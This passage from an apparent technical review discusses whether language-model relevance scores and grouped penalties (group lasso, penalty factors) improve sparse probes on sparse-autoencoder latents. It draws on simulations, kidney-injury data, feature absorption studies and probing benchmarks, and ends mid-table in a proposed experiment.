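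The generator also never produces scores worse than random, so these simulations tested only uninformative and partly correct scores, although Skinner and colleagues describe their method as robust to misleading ones. *Statsformer* reports a harsher test with inverted scores, but for a different method and only for prediction.

The simulations therefore show that cross-validation does not always prevent LLM-Lasso from producing worse coefficient estimates than the lasso. They do not show whether cross-validation would also have failed with the milder penalty factors used in the LLM-Lasso paper.

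### Predicting kidney injury

Skinner and colleagues also tried their prior on unpublished records of heart surgery patients at Baylor College of Medicine. They predicted the rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney injury, 60 hours after surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, each with more than 1,000 possible predictors. GPT-5.2 scored the predictors from 1 to 5 under detailed instructions, such as to give average measurements low scores if the highest or lowest value would be more informative. The scores therefore partly reflect the researchers' own judgment.

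The table shows the mean squared error on held-out patients, multiplied by 100.

| Patients | Spike-and-slab | With the prior | Spike-and-slab lasso | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Immunocompromised | 17.57 | 17.17 | 14.30 | 13.71 |

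The prior lowered the error of ordinary spike-and-slab selection in every group, by 5 per cent on average. With the spike-and-slab lasso, which performed better, the prior lowered the error in four groups and raised it in patients with liver disease. Each of the four reductions was smaller than the largest standard error reported for its group, but the increase for liver disease was three times its standard error, so the prior's clearest effect on this method was harmful. In four of the five groups, switching to the spike-and-slab lasso without a prior reduced the error more than adding the prior to ordinary spike-and-slab selection did.

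Learning how far to trust the scores was still better than using the language model's numbers directly, at least for ordinary spike-and-slab selection. When Skinner and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for inclusion probabilities and used them unchanged, the error rose in every group, for example from 6.83 to 10.21 for Black men. The spike-and-slab lasso was much less sensitive to these probabilities, and in two groups it did better with them than without any prior. The experiment did not include LLM-Lasso, so the evidence for the disagreement between the two approaches comes from simulated data.

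For patients over 80, they repeated the analysis with five prompts and five sets of scores from each. Ordinary spike-and-slab selection improved with 24 of the 25 sets. For the spike-and-slab lasso, two prompts consistently helped and two hurt. The benefit for both methods tended to grow with fewer training patients, as one would expect of a useful prior.

The prior also changed which features the method selected. In the full dataset, the inclusion probability of red blood cell transfusions during surgery rose from 0.025 to 0.602, past the threshold of 0.5. Skinner and colleagues say this recovered an important predictor, because medical studies associate transfusions with kidney injury. But GPT-5.2 had given transfusions a score of 4, presumably because it had learned of the same association in training. The medical literature therefore supports the score but does not independently confirm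 that the method selected the right feature.

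## The case for priors about groups of features

Methods that use outside knowledge have so far needed someone to judge which features are relevant. It may be easier to judge which features belong together. For example, one latent may represent words that begin with a capital L, and another words that begin with a lowercase l. A researcher can be fairly confident that the two have similar functions without knowing whether they matter for a particular concept. The labels can then determine whether the pair is relevant. Supporters of this approach can argue that these groupings are safer than relevance scores, and that one set of groups can be used for many concepts.

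Statisticians sometimes know the groups in advance, as with the yes-or-no variables that encode a single categorical variable. The review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) contrasts this case with related genes, whose grouping is unknown. Latents are more like the genes, so someone has to group them first.

### Penalties on whole groups

Suppose the features are divided into groups, with p_g features in group g and β_g the vector of their coefficients. The group lasso minimises

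½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ_g √p_g‖β_g‖

where ‖β_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. This length has a sharp corner only where every coefficient in the group is zero. The penalty can therefore remove a whole group, but it generally doesn't remove single members of a group that stays in. If every group has one member, the method is the ordinary lasso.

For uncorrelated features of unit norm, the solution is

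β_g = max(1 − λ√p_g/‖z_g‖, 0)·z_g

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this operation the block soft-threshold in *Structuring Sparsity*. A group enters the model when ‖z_g‖ exceeds λ√p_g, or equivalently when the root mean square of its z values exceeds λ. The lasso compares each |z_j| with λ separately.

For a group of four features with λ = 1, the group lasso keeps the group only if ‖z_g‖ exceeds 2. If z = (1.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.8), then ‖z_g‖ = √5.2 = 2.28, so the group lasso keeps all four features and multiplies each z value by 1 − 2/2.28 = 0.12. The lasso would keep only the first two. If z = (1.9, 0, 0, 0), then ‖z_g‖ = 1.9, so the group lasso drops all four features, including the one real feature, which the lasso would keep.

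The sparse group lasso combines the two penalties:

λ(1 − α) Σ_g √p_g‖β_g‖ + λα Σ_j |β_j|

The sparse group lasso is the group lasso at α = 0 and the lasso at α = 1. With uncorrelated features, it first moves each z_j towards zero by λα, stopping at zero, and then applies the group rule with a threshold of λ(1 − α)√p_g. The table shows the coefficients for both examples.

| Method (λ = 1) | z = (1.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.8) | z = (1.9, 0, 0, 0) |
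|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.40, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0, 0, 0 |
| Group lasso | 0.17, 0.17, 0.10, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sparse group lasso, α = 0.5 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.40, 0, 0, 0 |

At α = 0.5, the sparse group lasso keeps all four features in the first example and only the real one in the second. At α = 0.9, it would drop the two weaker features in the first example, as the lasso does. The result therefore depends on α, which someone has to either choose by hand or tune on the same scarce labels as λ.

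Grouping helps most when a concept is spread over several features, each with weak evidence. Suppose the 16,000 uncorrelated latents in the earlier example, which had 100 labels, are arranged in 4,000 groups of four. To keep false selections to about one on average, the threshold is a correlation of 0.40 for a single latent, and about 0.46 for the square root of a group's summed squared correlations. If all four latents in a group have a true correlation of 0.3 with the label, each passes the single threshold about 15 per cent of the time, and at least one passes about half the time. The group passes its own threshold about 95 per cent of the time. If only one of the four is relevant, the group passes about 11 per cent of the time, and selecting it also selects three irrelevant latents. So in this example a correct group improves the chance of detection far more than a mostly irrelevant group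 reduces it.

### One penalty factor per group

Groups can also influence the penalty factors without forcing their members to enter together. Boulesteix, De Bin and colleagues (2017), in *IPF-LASSO*, proposed this for medical studies that collect several types of data from the same patients, such as gene expression and DNA methylation. Each data type gets its own factor, so the penalty is

Σ_g λ_g Σ_{j in g} |β_j|

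Within a group, each feature still has to exceed the threshold λ_g by itself. In the second example above, a group with λ_g = 1 would keep its one real feature and drop the other three. *Accounting for grouped predictor variables or pathways in high-dimensional penalized Cox regression* describes how to choose the factors from a list of candidate combinations, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times.

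Tay and colleagues' method in *Feature-weighted elastic net* can fit the factors together with the coefficients. With groups, it uses one parameter θ_g per group and sets

w_g = Σ_h p_h·exp(θ_h) / (p·exp(θ_g))

so that equal parameters make every factor 1. A short calculation links this formula to the group lasso. Suppose the penalty charges for squared coefficients, Σ_g w_g‖β_g‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest value that any choice of θ can give is (1/p)(Σ_g √p_g‖β_g‖)², which is the square of the group lasso penalty divided by p. The group lasso can therefore be seen as a method that fits one factor per group.

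A few group factors are less noisy than p separate ones because each is estimated from many features. If the noise in every z_j has standard deviation 1, then z_j² for an irrelevant feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.4, so a single feature's value is weak evidence about whether it should get a low factor. The average of z_j² over 1,000 irrelevant and uncorrelated latents has a standard deviation of 0.045. If 20 of the 1,000 have a true z of 3, the average rises by 0.18, or four standard deviations. Few of those 20 would stand out individually among 16,000 latents, but the labels would show that their group should get a lower penalty. Near-copies within a group weaken this argument because they add little independent evidence.

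Searching for the factors can still take a lot of computation. Neuroscientists who predict brain activity from several sets of features often use ridge regression with one penalty per set. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) tried 18 values for each penalty, which makes 324 combinations for two sets and would make 5,832 for three. *σ-Ridge* (2020) reduces the search by using a statistical model to set the penalties for a given noise level, and cross-validation to choose the noise level.

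Even with few factors, the choice between them can go wrong. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) warns that a set of features can be selected because it improves predictions on validation data, yet make predictions worse on test data. The choice of η can go wrong in the same way.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Group penalties are useful for latents only if relevant latents tend to come in groups, and the way SAEs are trained gives some reason to expect that they do. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, trained an ordinary probe on its activations for each letter, and compared these probes with the latents in public SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE had single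 latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

One reason was feature splitting, in which several narrower latents share a concept that a single latent could cover. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a small l and another for words starting with a capital L. Chanin and colleagues detected such cases with sparse probes, counting an extra latent as part of a split if raising k by one increased F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped clearly from k = 1 to k = 2 for the letter L but hardly rose for N. In splits like the one for L, adding the second latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

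The other reason, which the researchers named feature absorption, is harder to notice. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activations. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Once the researchers removed the part of its direction along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

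The sparsity penalty explains this. An SAE could represent "short" with two active latents, one for the word and one for the letter S. It can get the same reconstruction with one active latent if the word latent includes the S direction and the letter latent stays at zero. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this mechanism on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

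Their measurements stopped at layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token, so ablation at the original word has little effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later measure that works more consistently across layers because it uses each latent's direct contribution to the probe instead of ablation. Oozeer and colleagues found that absorption also depends on the training rule. In SAEs for a small Pythia model, it fell substantially when only latents with high total activity across a batch of tokens were eligible to activate.

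An SAE may also fail to learn the specific latents at all. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. Suppose k kinds of fruit are mentioned together, and each has a specific part of size r that a general fruit latent doesn't capture. Using the general latent alone saves a penalty of λ(k − 1) and adds a reconstruction error of kr². It is therefore the cheaper code when

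λ > r²k/(k − 1)

where λ is the SAE's own sparsity penalty. No grouping can help a probe find the specific fruits in that case, because the dictionary has no latents for them.

Groups can also come from concepts with several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among such features, and one feature can receive many of them. Fel and colleagues show an example in the image classifier InceptionV1, where individual SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, while a single learned block of directions covers every orientation.

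### Four ways to form the groups

Each SAE latent has a direction in the dictionary, and the simplest method groups latents with similar directions. This should put the two latents for L together, since both align with the probe for L. It would probably miss the latent for "short", whose direction has little in common with the S direction. It can also separate latents that belong together on a circle. If seven latents for the days of the week pointed in evenly spaced directions around a circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but days three apart would have −0.90.

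Grouping latents that fire together has almost the opposite weakness, because token-level statistics would separate the latents that splitting and absorption have divided. Latents for capital and lowercase initial letters never fire on the same token, and the latent for "short" fires where the one for S does not. Counting over whole texts avoids this, but it also joins latents for different topics that tend to appear in the same texts, such as football and baseball. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that clusters of latents that fire together are related to clusters based on the latents' directions, but only at a coarse scale, which is not precise enough to show that two particular latents belong together.

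Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured how much correlated concepts mislead this kind of grouping. They built artificial activations from 128 known features, with four present in each example. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles and helices. They then trained an SAE, grouped its latents by their firing statistics, and measured how much of each feature's variation the best-matching group reconstructed.

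| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Groups from ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Groups from partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ValuePCA lost most of its advantage when concepts occurred together. Partial correlations, which measure how two latents vary together with the others held fixed, lost much less. In both cases the groups were still better than single latents on average. The scores measure reconstruction, though, and a probe might be more sensitive to groups that join two concepts.

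Automated descriptions of latents offer a third basis for groups. Oozeer and colleagues compare latents from different SAEs by averaging the similarity of their directions and the similarity of numerical representations of their descriptions. The same measure could group latents within one SAE. Descriptions could connect latents for the days of the week even where their directions differ. But a latent described as "the word short" would be closer to one for "brief" than to one for words starting with S, so grouping by description would also miss the absorbed latent.

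Layers are the only groups here that researchers know exactly, and they come from the network's design rather than from its activations or descriptions of those activations. But they are far too large for the group lasso. If a layer of 16,384 neurons had one relevant neuron, that neuron would need a z value above 128λ for the group lasso to select the layer, and the other 16,383 neurons would be selected too. Layers are better suited to group-level penalty factors, which could encode the observation that context neurons are more common in middle layers.

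One possible solution to splitting and absorption is a hierarchy, with the latent for S above those for individual words. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested current SAEs on visual data and found that good hierarchies remain hard to establish. Some latents also don't fit into a single branch. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle". The combined latent would belong under both colour and shape.

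### The cost of wrong groups

Merging unrelated features can do more harm than splitting a true group. Suppose the true group has z = (1.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.8) and λ is still 1. Splitting it into two pairs gives each pair a threshold of √2 = 1.41. The stronger pair has length 1.98 and enters, while the weaker has length 1.13 and stays out, which is the same selection the lasso makes. Merging the group with four irrelevant features whose z values are zero leaves its length at 2.28 but raises the threshold to √8 = 2.83, so all four relevant features drop out.

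More labels can compensate, but a single relevant feature in a group of p_g has to reach √p_g times the usual threshold, which takes p_g times as many labels. Merging also produces false selections when the evidence for one feature is strong. For example, a group with z = (3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is selected whole, although the last three values could easily be noise. If they are, three of the four selected features are false, which is a serious error for someone who reads the selected set as a finding.

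Group-level penalty factors are safer than the group lasso. If the groups are random and large, relevant features are spread about evenly among them. The labels then give little reason to make the factors unequal, so the fit should stay close to the ordinary lasso. In the group lasso, random groups change which features are selected at any λ large enough to remove features. The claim that group knowledge is safer than relevance scores is therefore more convincing for penalty factors than for the group lasso.

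Another cautious option is to link features without requiring them to enter together. Slawski and colleagues use a penalty of the form

λ₁ Σ_j |β_j| + λ₂ Σ (β_j − β_k)²

where the second sum covers every pair of linked features. Given two identical French latents with a link, this penalty divides the coefficient equally between them, where the lasso would choose arbitrarily. The cost of a wrong link is mild. Take two uncorrelated features with z = (1.9, 0), λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5. The link reduces the first coefficient from 0.9 to 0.45 and leaves the second at zero, so the selection is unchanged. Slawski and colleagues designed the penalty for features such as neighbouring pixels or sound frequencies, where similar coefficients are plausible. Latents that differ fivefold in how strongly they fire would need rescaling first.

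Whether two features belong in the same group also depends on the concept being probed, so one set of groups may not suit every probe. The latents for capital and small L belong together in a probe for words starting with L, but a probe for capitalised words should use only the capital-L latent. A group of sports latents suits a probe for sport but not one for football. The sparse group lasso can handle both cases better than the group lasso, but only if the labels are informative enough to distinguish between the members of a group.

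Even with a correct group, a probe can't learn a nonzero coefficient for a latent that never fires in the training texts. Suppose an absorbing latent fires on 1 per cent of words starting with S, and the training set has 50 such words. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the latent fires on none of them. In that case, its column contains no information about the label, so any positive penalty keeps its coefficient at zero. A researcher could still notice the latent in the list of group members, but the fitted probe would miss the words it covers.

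### Group penalties in interpretability

No published study seems to have fitted a labelled probe with a group penalty to a language model's neurons or SAE latents. Recent probes still penalise features separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows the procedure of Kantamneni and colleagues, including its lasso penalty. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from SAE concepts. Its probe for adverse events kept 222 concepts, but the penalty does not show which of them are parts of the same concept.

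The nearest example with labelled data is *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), which uses a group lasso to match variables learned by a model to human concepts and proves a theorem about the estimator. These variables are not language model neurons or SAE latents, so the result does not show how well a group penalty would work when latents are split or absorbed.

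Researchers have instead mostly used group sparsity to train better dictionaries, a direction that Chanin and colleagues suggested in 2024. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) selects whole blocks of directions so that one block can carry a feature that would otherwise split. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds structured penalties to SAEs for language models. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), the groups consist of image patches rather than latents, and the penalty encourages the patches in a group to activate the same latents.

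Fel and colleagues come closest to testing groups in a probe. They trained three types of block-sparse dictionary, one with a group lasso penalty. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, they looked for the single block or single latent that best detected each of 1,000 image classes. Blocks had a higher F1 than latents at every level of sparsity they tried, and larger blocks increased the advantage. Part of the gain may come from a block having several coordinates, while a latent has only one. The dictionaries also learned their blocks during training, so the experiment doesn't show that grouping the latents of an existing SAE would work as well.

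Learned blocks can also be wrong. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some features split across two blocks even when the features in their artificial data occurred independently, and that one three-dimensional block sometimes covered up to three unrelated straight-line features. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 per cent on the data with correlated features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows selected groups from other methods responding to unrelated regions of real images, and uses annotated objects to guide the grouping. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks, and seeing an effect required ablating quite a few blocks at once.

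## Whether language models' judgments improve sparse probes

Training a probe on SAE latents already relies on prior knowledge, because it assumes that the target concept corresponds to a few of the latents the SAE learned without labels. If that assumption is right, latents should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. Asking a language model which latents are relevant adds more specific prior knowledge. Researchers have tested SAE latents as probe inputs on more than a hundred classification tasks, but the nearest test of choosing latents with a language model covers only three.

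### Probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, including some they expected to be hard. In one of these, the probe must predict whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether one sentence entails a second. They recorded activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best, at the last token of each text.

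They scored each probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The experiment compared a toolkit of five methods that use the raw activations with a second toolkit that added probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents. The five methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method in each toolkit with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. The difference in test AUC between the toolkits estimates how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes. Picking the best SAE probe by its test AUC would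 have exaggerated the gain, because its high score would have been partly due to luck.

| Condition | Range | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Toolkits | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Toolkits | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | Toolkits | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
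| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks, 300 test texts each | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows compare the methods directly because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, which made validation AUC a poor way to choose a method. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again gave no average gain under the first four conditions, and the researchers did not repeat the shift test.

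The result for scarce data is weaker evidence about probes sparse enough to interpret. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, then the smallest SAE, then the largest k. The toolkit therefore tended to use 128 latents at the smallest sample sizes.

One apparent success for latents shrank when the baseline improved. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when they could use each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the baseline could also combine tokens, by learning how much weight to give each. These percentages match one, nine and four datasets out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

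More recently, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to pick the single best latent for each class, and picked the best raw coordinate, which involves no sparse training, in the same way. The raw coordinates had a higher AUC than the latents on fresh texts in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. However, the 18 settings came from only nine combinations of model and task, and the latents and coordinates were picked from candidate pools of different sizes.

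In one case, a single latent seemed to correct bad labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. The latent fired on many sentences that were marked grammatical but looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression.

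However, the vote on those sentences is always the opposite of the original label, so a classifier scores higher just by having learned the original labels less well. Over all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences using logistic regression once they looked for them.

These results give good reason not to expect probes to predict better on latents than on raw activations. They don't show whether importance scores help a probe choose among latents, because the main comparison was with dense probes on raw activations, and a dense probe can predict well without singling out any feature. Someone who wants a short list of features needs to compare a sparse probe that uses the scores with one that doesn't.

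### Pruning latents by relevance

In the closest test of a language model's judgment, Kantamneni and colleagues used three tasks on which SAE probes did badly after a distribution shift: telling whether a name belongs to a politician, whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and whether a sentence answers a question (the QNLI dataset). For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means, out of about 131,000, and had o1 rank them by relevance, using descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also told o1 about the shift and asked it to rank latents low if they seemed spurious given that shift. They then fitted a probe to the top k latents in o1's ranking, for every k from 1 to 8, and tested it on the shifted data.

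If the low-ranked latents were picking up accidental patterns in the training data, dropping them should improve the AUC after the shift. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for QNLI, but lowered it by 0.077 for politicians. The paper's main text reports the politicians change as an increase. This must be an error, because the text concludes from the change that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists it as the only task on which pruning failed.

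The three changes add up to −0.001. If the tasks were a random sample, the spread between them would give the average effect a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.17 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. But the researchers chose tasks with poor results after the shift, so the sample was not random. The smallest change could also be noise, because an AUC near 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 300 test texts split evenly between the classes. Pruning by relevance sometimes goes with better generalisation and sometimes with worse, but three datasets are too few to show which is more common.

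For "living room", the shift consisted of translating the texts into French. The table gives the AUC of each latent by itself.

| o1's rank | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor locations and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
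| 5 | Travel and tourism | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Kantamneni and colleagues observe that, apart from the last latent, o1's ranking roughly follows the French results, which o1 had not seen. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French AUC is 0.75 for the first seven latents but only 0.17 for all eight, because the latent that o1 put last had the highest French AUC. Ranking the latents by their English AUC gives a correlation of 0.21, so on this task ranking by the labels alone predicted the French results about as well as o1 did. Both rankings put the same latent first, so a researcher who kept the latent with the highest English AUC would have built the same one-latent probe without asking a language model.

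The top latent shows that relevance judgments can miss a latent's dependence on language. Its description was accurate and o1 was right to rank it first, but the description did not mention English. The latent's AUC fell from 0.99 on English test texts to 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French.

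The design also gave o1 little chance to help. It could only reorder eight latents already chosen using the labels, so it could not add a relevant latent that the difference in means had missed. Labels were plentiful, whereas a prior should be most valuable when they are scarce. Pruning also excluded the seven lower-ranked latents on the politician task, where a weighted penalty could have made them harder to select without excluding them.

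### Labels as importance scores

A language model scoring a gene can draw on published research about that gene, but a model scoring a latent has only the automated label. The score can therefore be wrong because the label is wrong, or because the model misjudges what a correct label implies for the task.

Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each of the 113 tasks and had GPT-4o label it. Some of the labels were wrong. The latent that best identified places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was about names of researchers and scientific authors. A prior based on that label would have raised the threshold for the best latent. For a latent in the same SAE that detected clickbait with an AUC of 0.967, GPT-4o's label was about events and activities in particular places and Claude's was about travel and tourism, neither of which suggests clickbait.

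A low score would sometimes be useful even for a latent that predicts well. A latent labelled as mathematical or programming notation reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on four tasks, including three about news topics, apparently because it responded to the length of the text. It belongs to the support for those datasets, since length predicts the label there, but a researcher who wants to know where the network represents news topics would want to exclude it. Here the prior reflects what the researcher is looking for, and following it could reduce accuracy on texts from the same source.

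Researchers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts when the latent fires. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, a language model uses the label to guess whether the latent fires on new texts, and the interpretability score is the share of correct guesses. This score doesn't depend on any probing task, so a latent with a perfect label can be irrelevant to the concept being probed.

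A label with a high score can be incomplete even as a description of what the latent responds to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a latent fires on texts that resemble its known examples. They collected 15 examples for each latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts without showing it any label. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They started with 10,000 latents from an SAE with a million and kept 2,061, after removing those that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

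Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2 per cent) had 0.2 or less, so low sensitivity was uncommon among latents that passed the filter. Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it.

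Low sensitivity matters for a prior because a latent's label describes where it fires but doesn't show which texts with the concept it misses. Suppose a latent fires on 20 per cent of texts with a concept and never on other texts. Its label would look ideal and get a top score, but its AUC would be only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, so larger dictionaries may have more latents of this kind. In preliminary tests, adding automated descriptions to the prompt that generated the texts made the texts less likely to activate the latent. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise.

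A language model judging a latent may also rely on something obvious and overlook the rest. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four stretches of protein on which a latent fired and one on which it did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 latents, 17 passed, meaning that Claude was right at least half the time.

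A simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent had fired on was correct in 36 per cent of 5,640 trials, compared with 34 per cent for the judge. It also passed 16 of the same 17 latents. Much of what the judge recognised was therefore probably just a repeated amino acid. The prompt's instruction to start from the amino acids may have caused part of the bias.

Separately, the same model wrote a description of each latent. The descriptions of the 17 latents that had passed each named an amino acid, and checks against the data confirmed all 17. Claims about context, such as that the amino acid binds zinc, held up in 11 of the 16 cases that Jedryszek and Crook could test, though some of the other five tests may have had too little data. For a probe that looks for zinc-binding sites, the claim about context determines whether a latent is relevant. A judge of text latents might similarly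 notice a shared word and miss how the texts use it, but an experiment on one layer of a protein model can't establish that.

High interpretability is also a weak guide to whether latents are useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its activations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE a SAEBench-style interpretability score and a steering score, for which a language model rated the steered text. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more interpretable latents also steered better in 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs.

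They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. They conclude that the association vanishes among these latents (τ = −0.07). However, they computed this τ between interpretability and the percentage improvement from the selection, and an SAE that already steered well has less room to improve. The study is also only indirect evidence about priors for probes, because it measures steering rather than probing and compares whole SAEs, whereas a prior has to distinguish between latents within one SAE.

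### Correct labels that don't settle relevance

Better labels would not remove every error, because a latent's relevance depends on more than what it responds to. In the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues studied, the latent for the word "short" also carried the information that the word starts with S. The correct label, "the word short", would give a language model little basis for scoring this latent above thousands of other word latents. The label would be just as accurate if another latent carried the letter information instead.

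Scoring latents one at a time also doesn't account for the other latents in the probe, so two identical French latents would both score high. Even an accurate label doesn't establish that the network uses the latent for the task. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a description of the texts that activate a latent can't specify how suppressing the latent changes the model's computation.

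### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared a probe on SAE latents with and without penalty factors based on a language model's relevance scores. The gains on gene expression and patient records are encouraging, but those features had names and an existing research literature.

Some related methods filter latents using judgments about them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a language model read each latent's label and keep the latent if it concerns a specific concept, topic, object or style, but drop it if it concerns generic formatting or grammar. This removes latents that are unlikely to be interesting for any topic, but the prompt does not mention a prediction task. Such a filter could also remove latents that reveal a spurious difference between classes. In one of the 113 datasets, a latent that fired mainly on full stops separated ChatGPT's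 writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the human texts more often ended in a space.

Another method, SHIFT, corrects a biased classifier by removing latents judged irrelevant to the task. It is usually tested on a set of biographies in which gender is a misleading clue to profession. *shift relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios* reports that deleting the gendered words and training a new probe also removes the bias. This makes the dataset a poor test of whether judgments about latents add anything, though it doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method.

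### An experiment that could decide the question

The 113 datasets, with the public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, would be a suitable starting point. A language model would score every latent from 0.1 to 1 for each task, using only the latent's label and a sentence about the task. An SAE with 16,000 latents would require about 1.8 million scores, or 36,000 prompts with 50 labels each. The researchers should write the labels from general text instead of the task's examples, and finalize the labels and scores before fitting any probes.

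They would then fit the weighted lasso to between 20 and 1,000 labelled texts, drawing perhaps 20 random samples at each size and using the same samples for every version of the method. They would also need to put all latents on a common scale. Otherwise, a latent whose activations are ten times larger needs a coefficient only a tenth as large, which has the same effect as dividing its penalty factor by ten.

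| Scores | What a comparison with the real scores would measure |
|---|---|
| All equal | Whether the prior helps at all |
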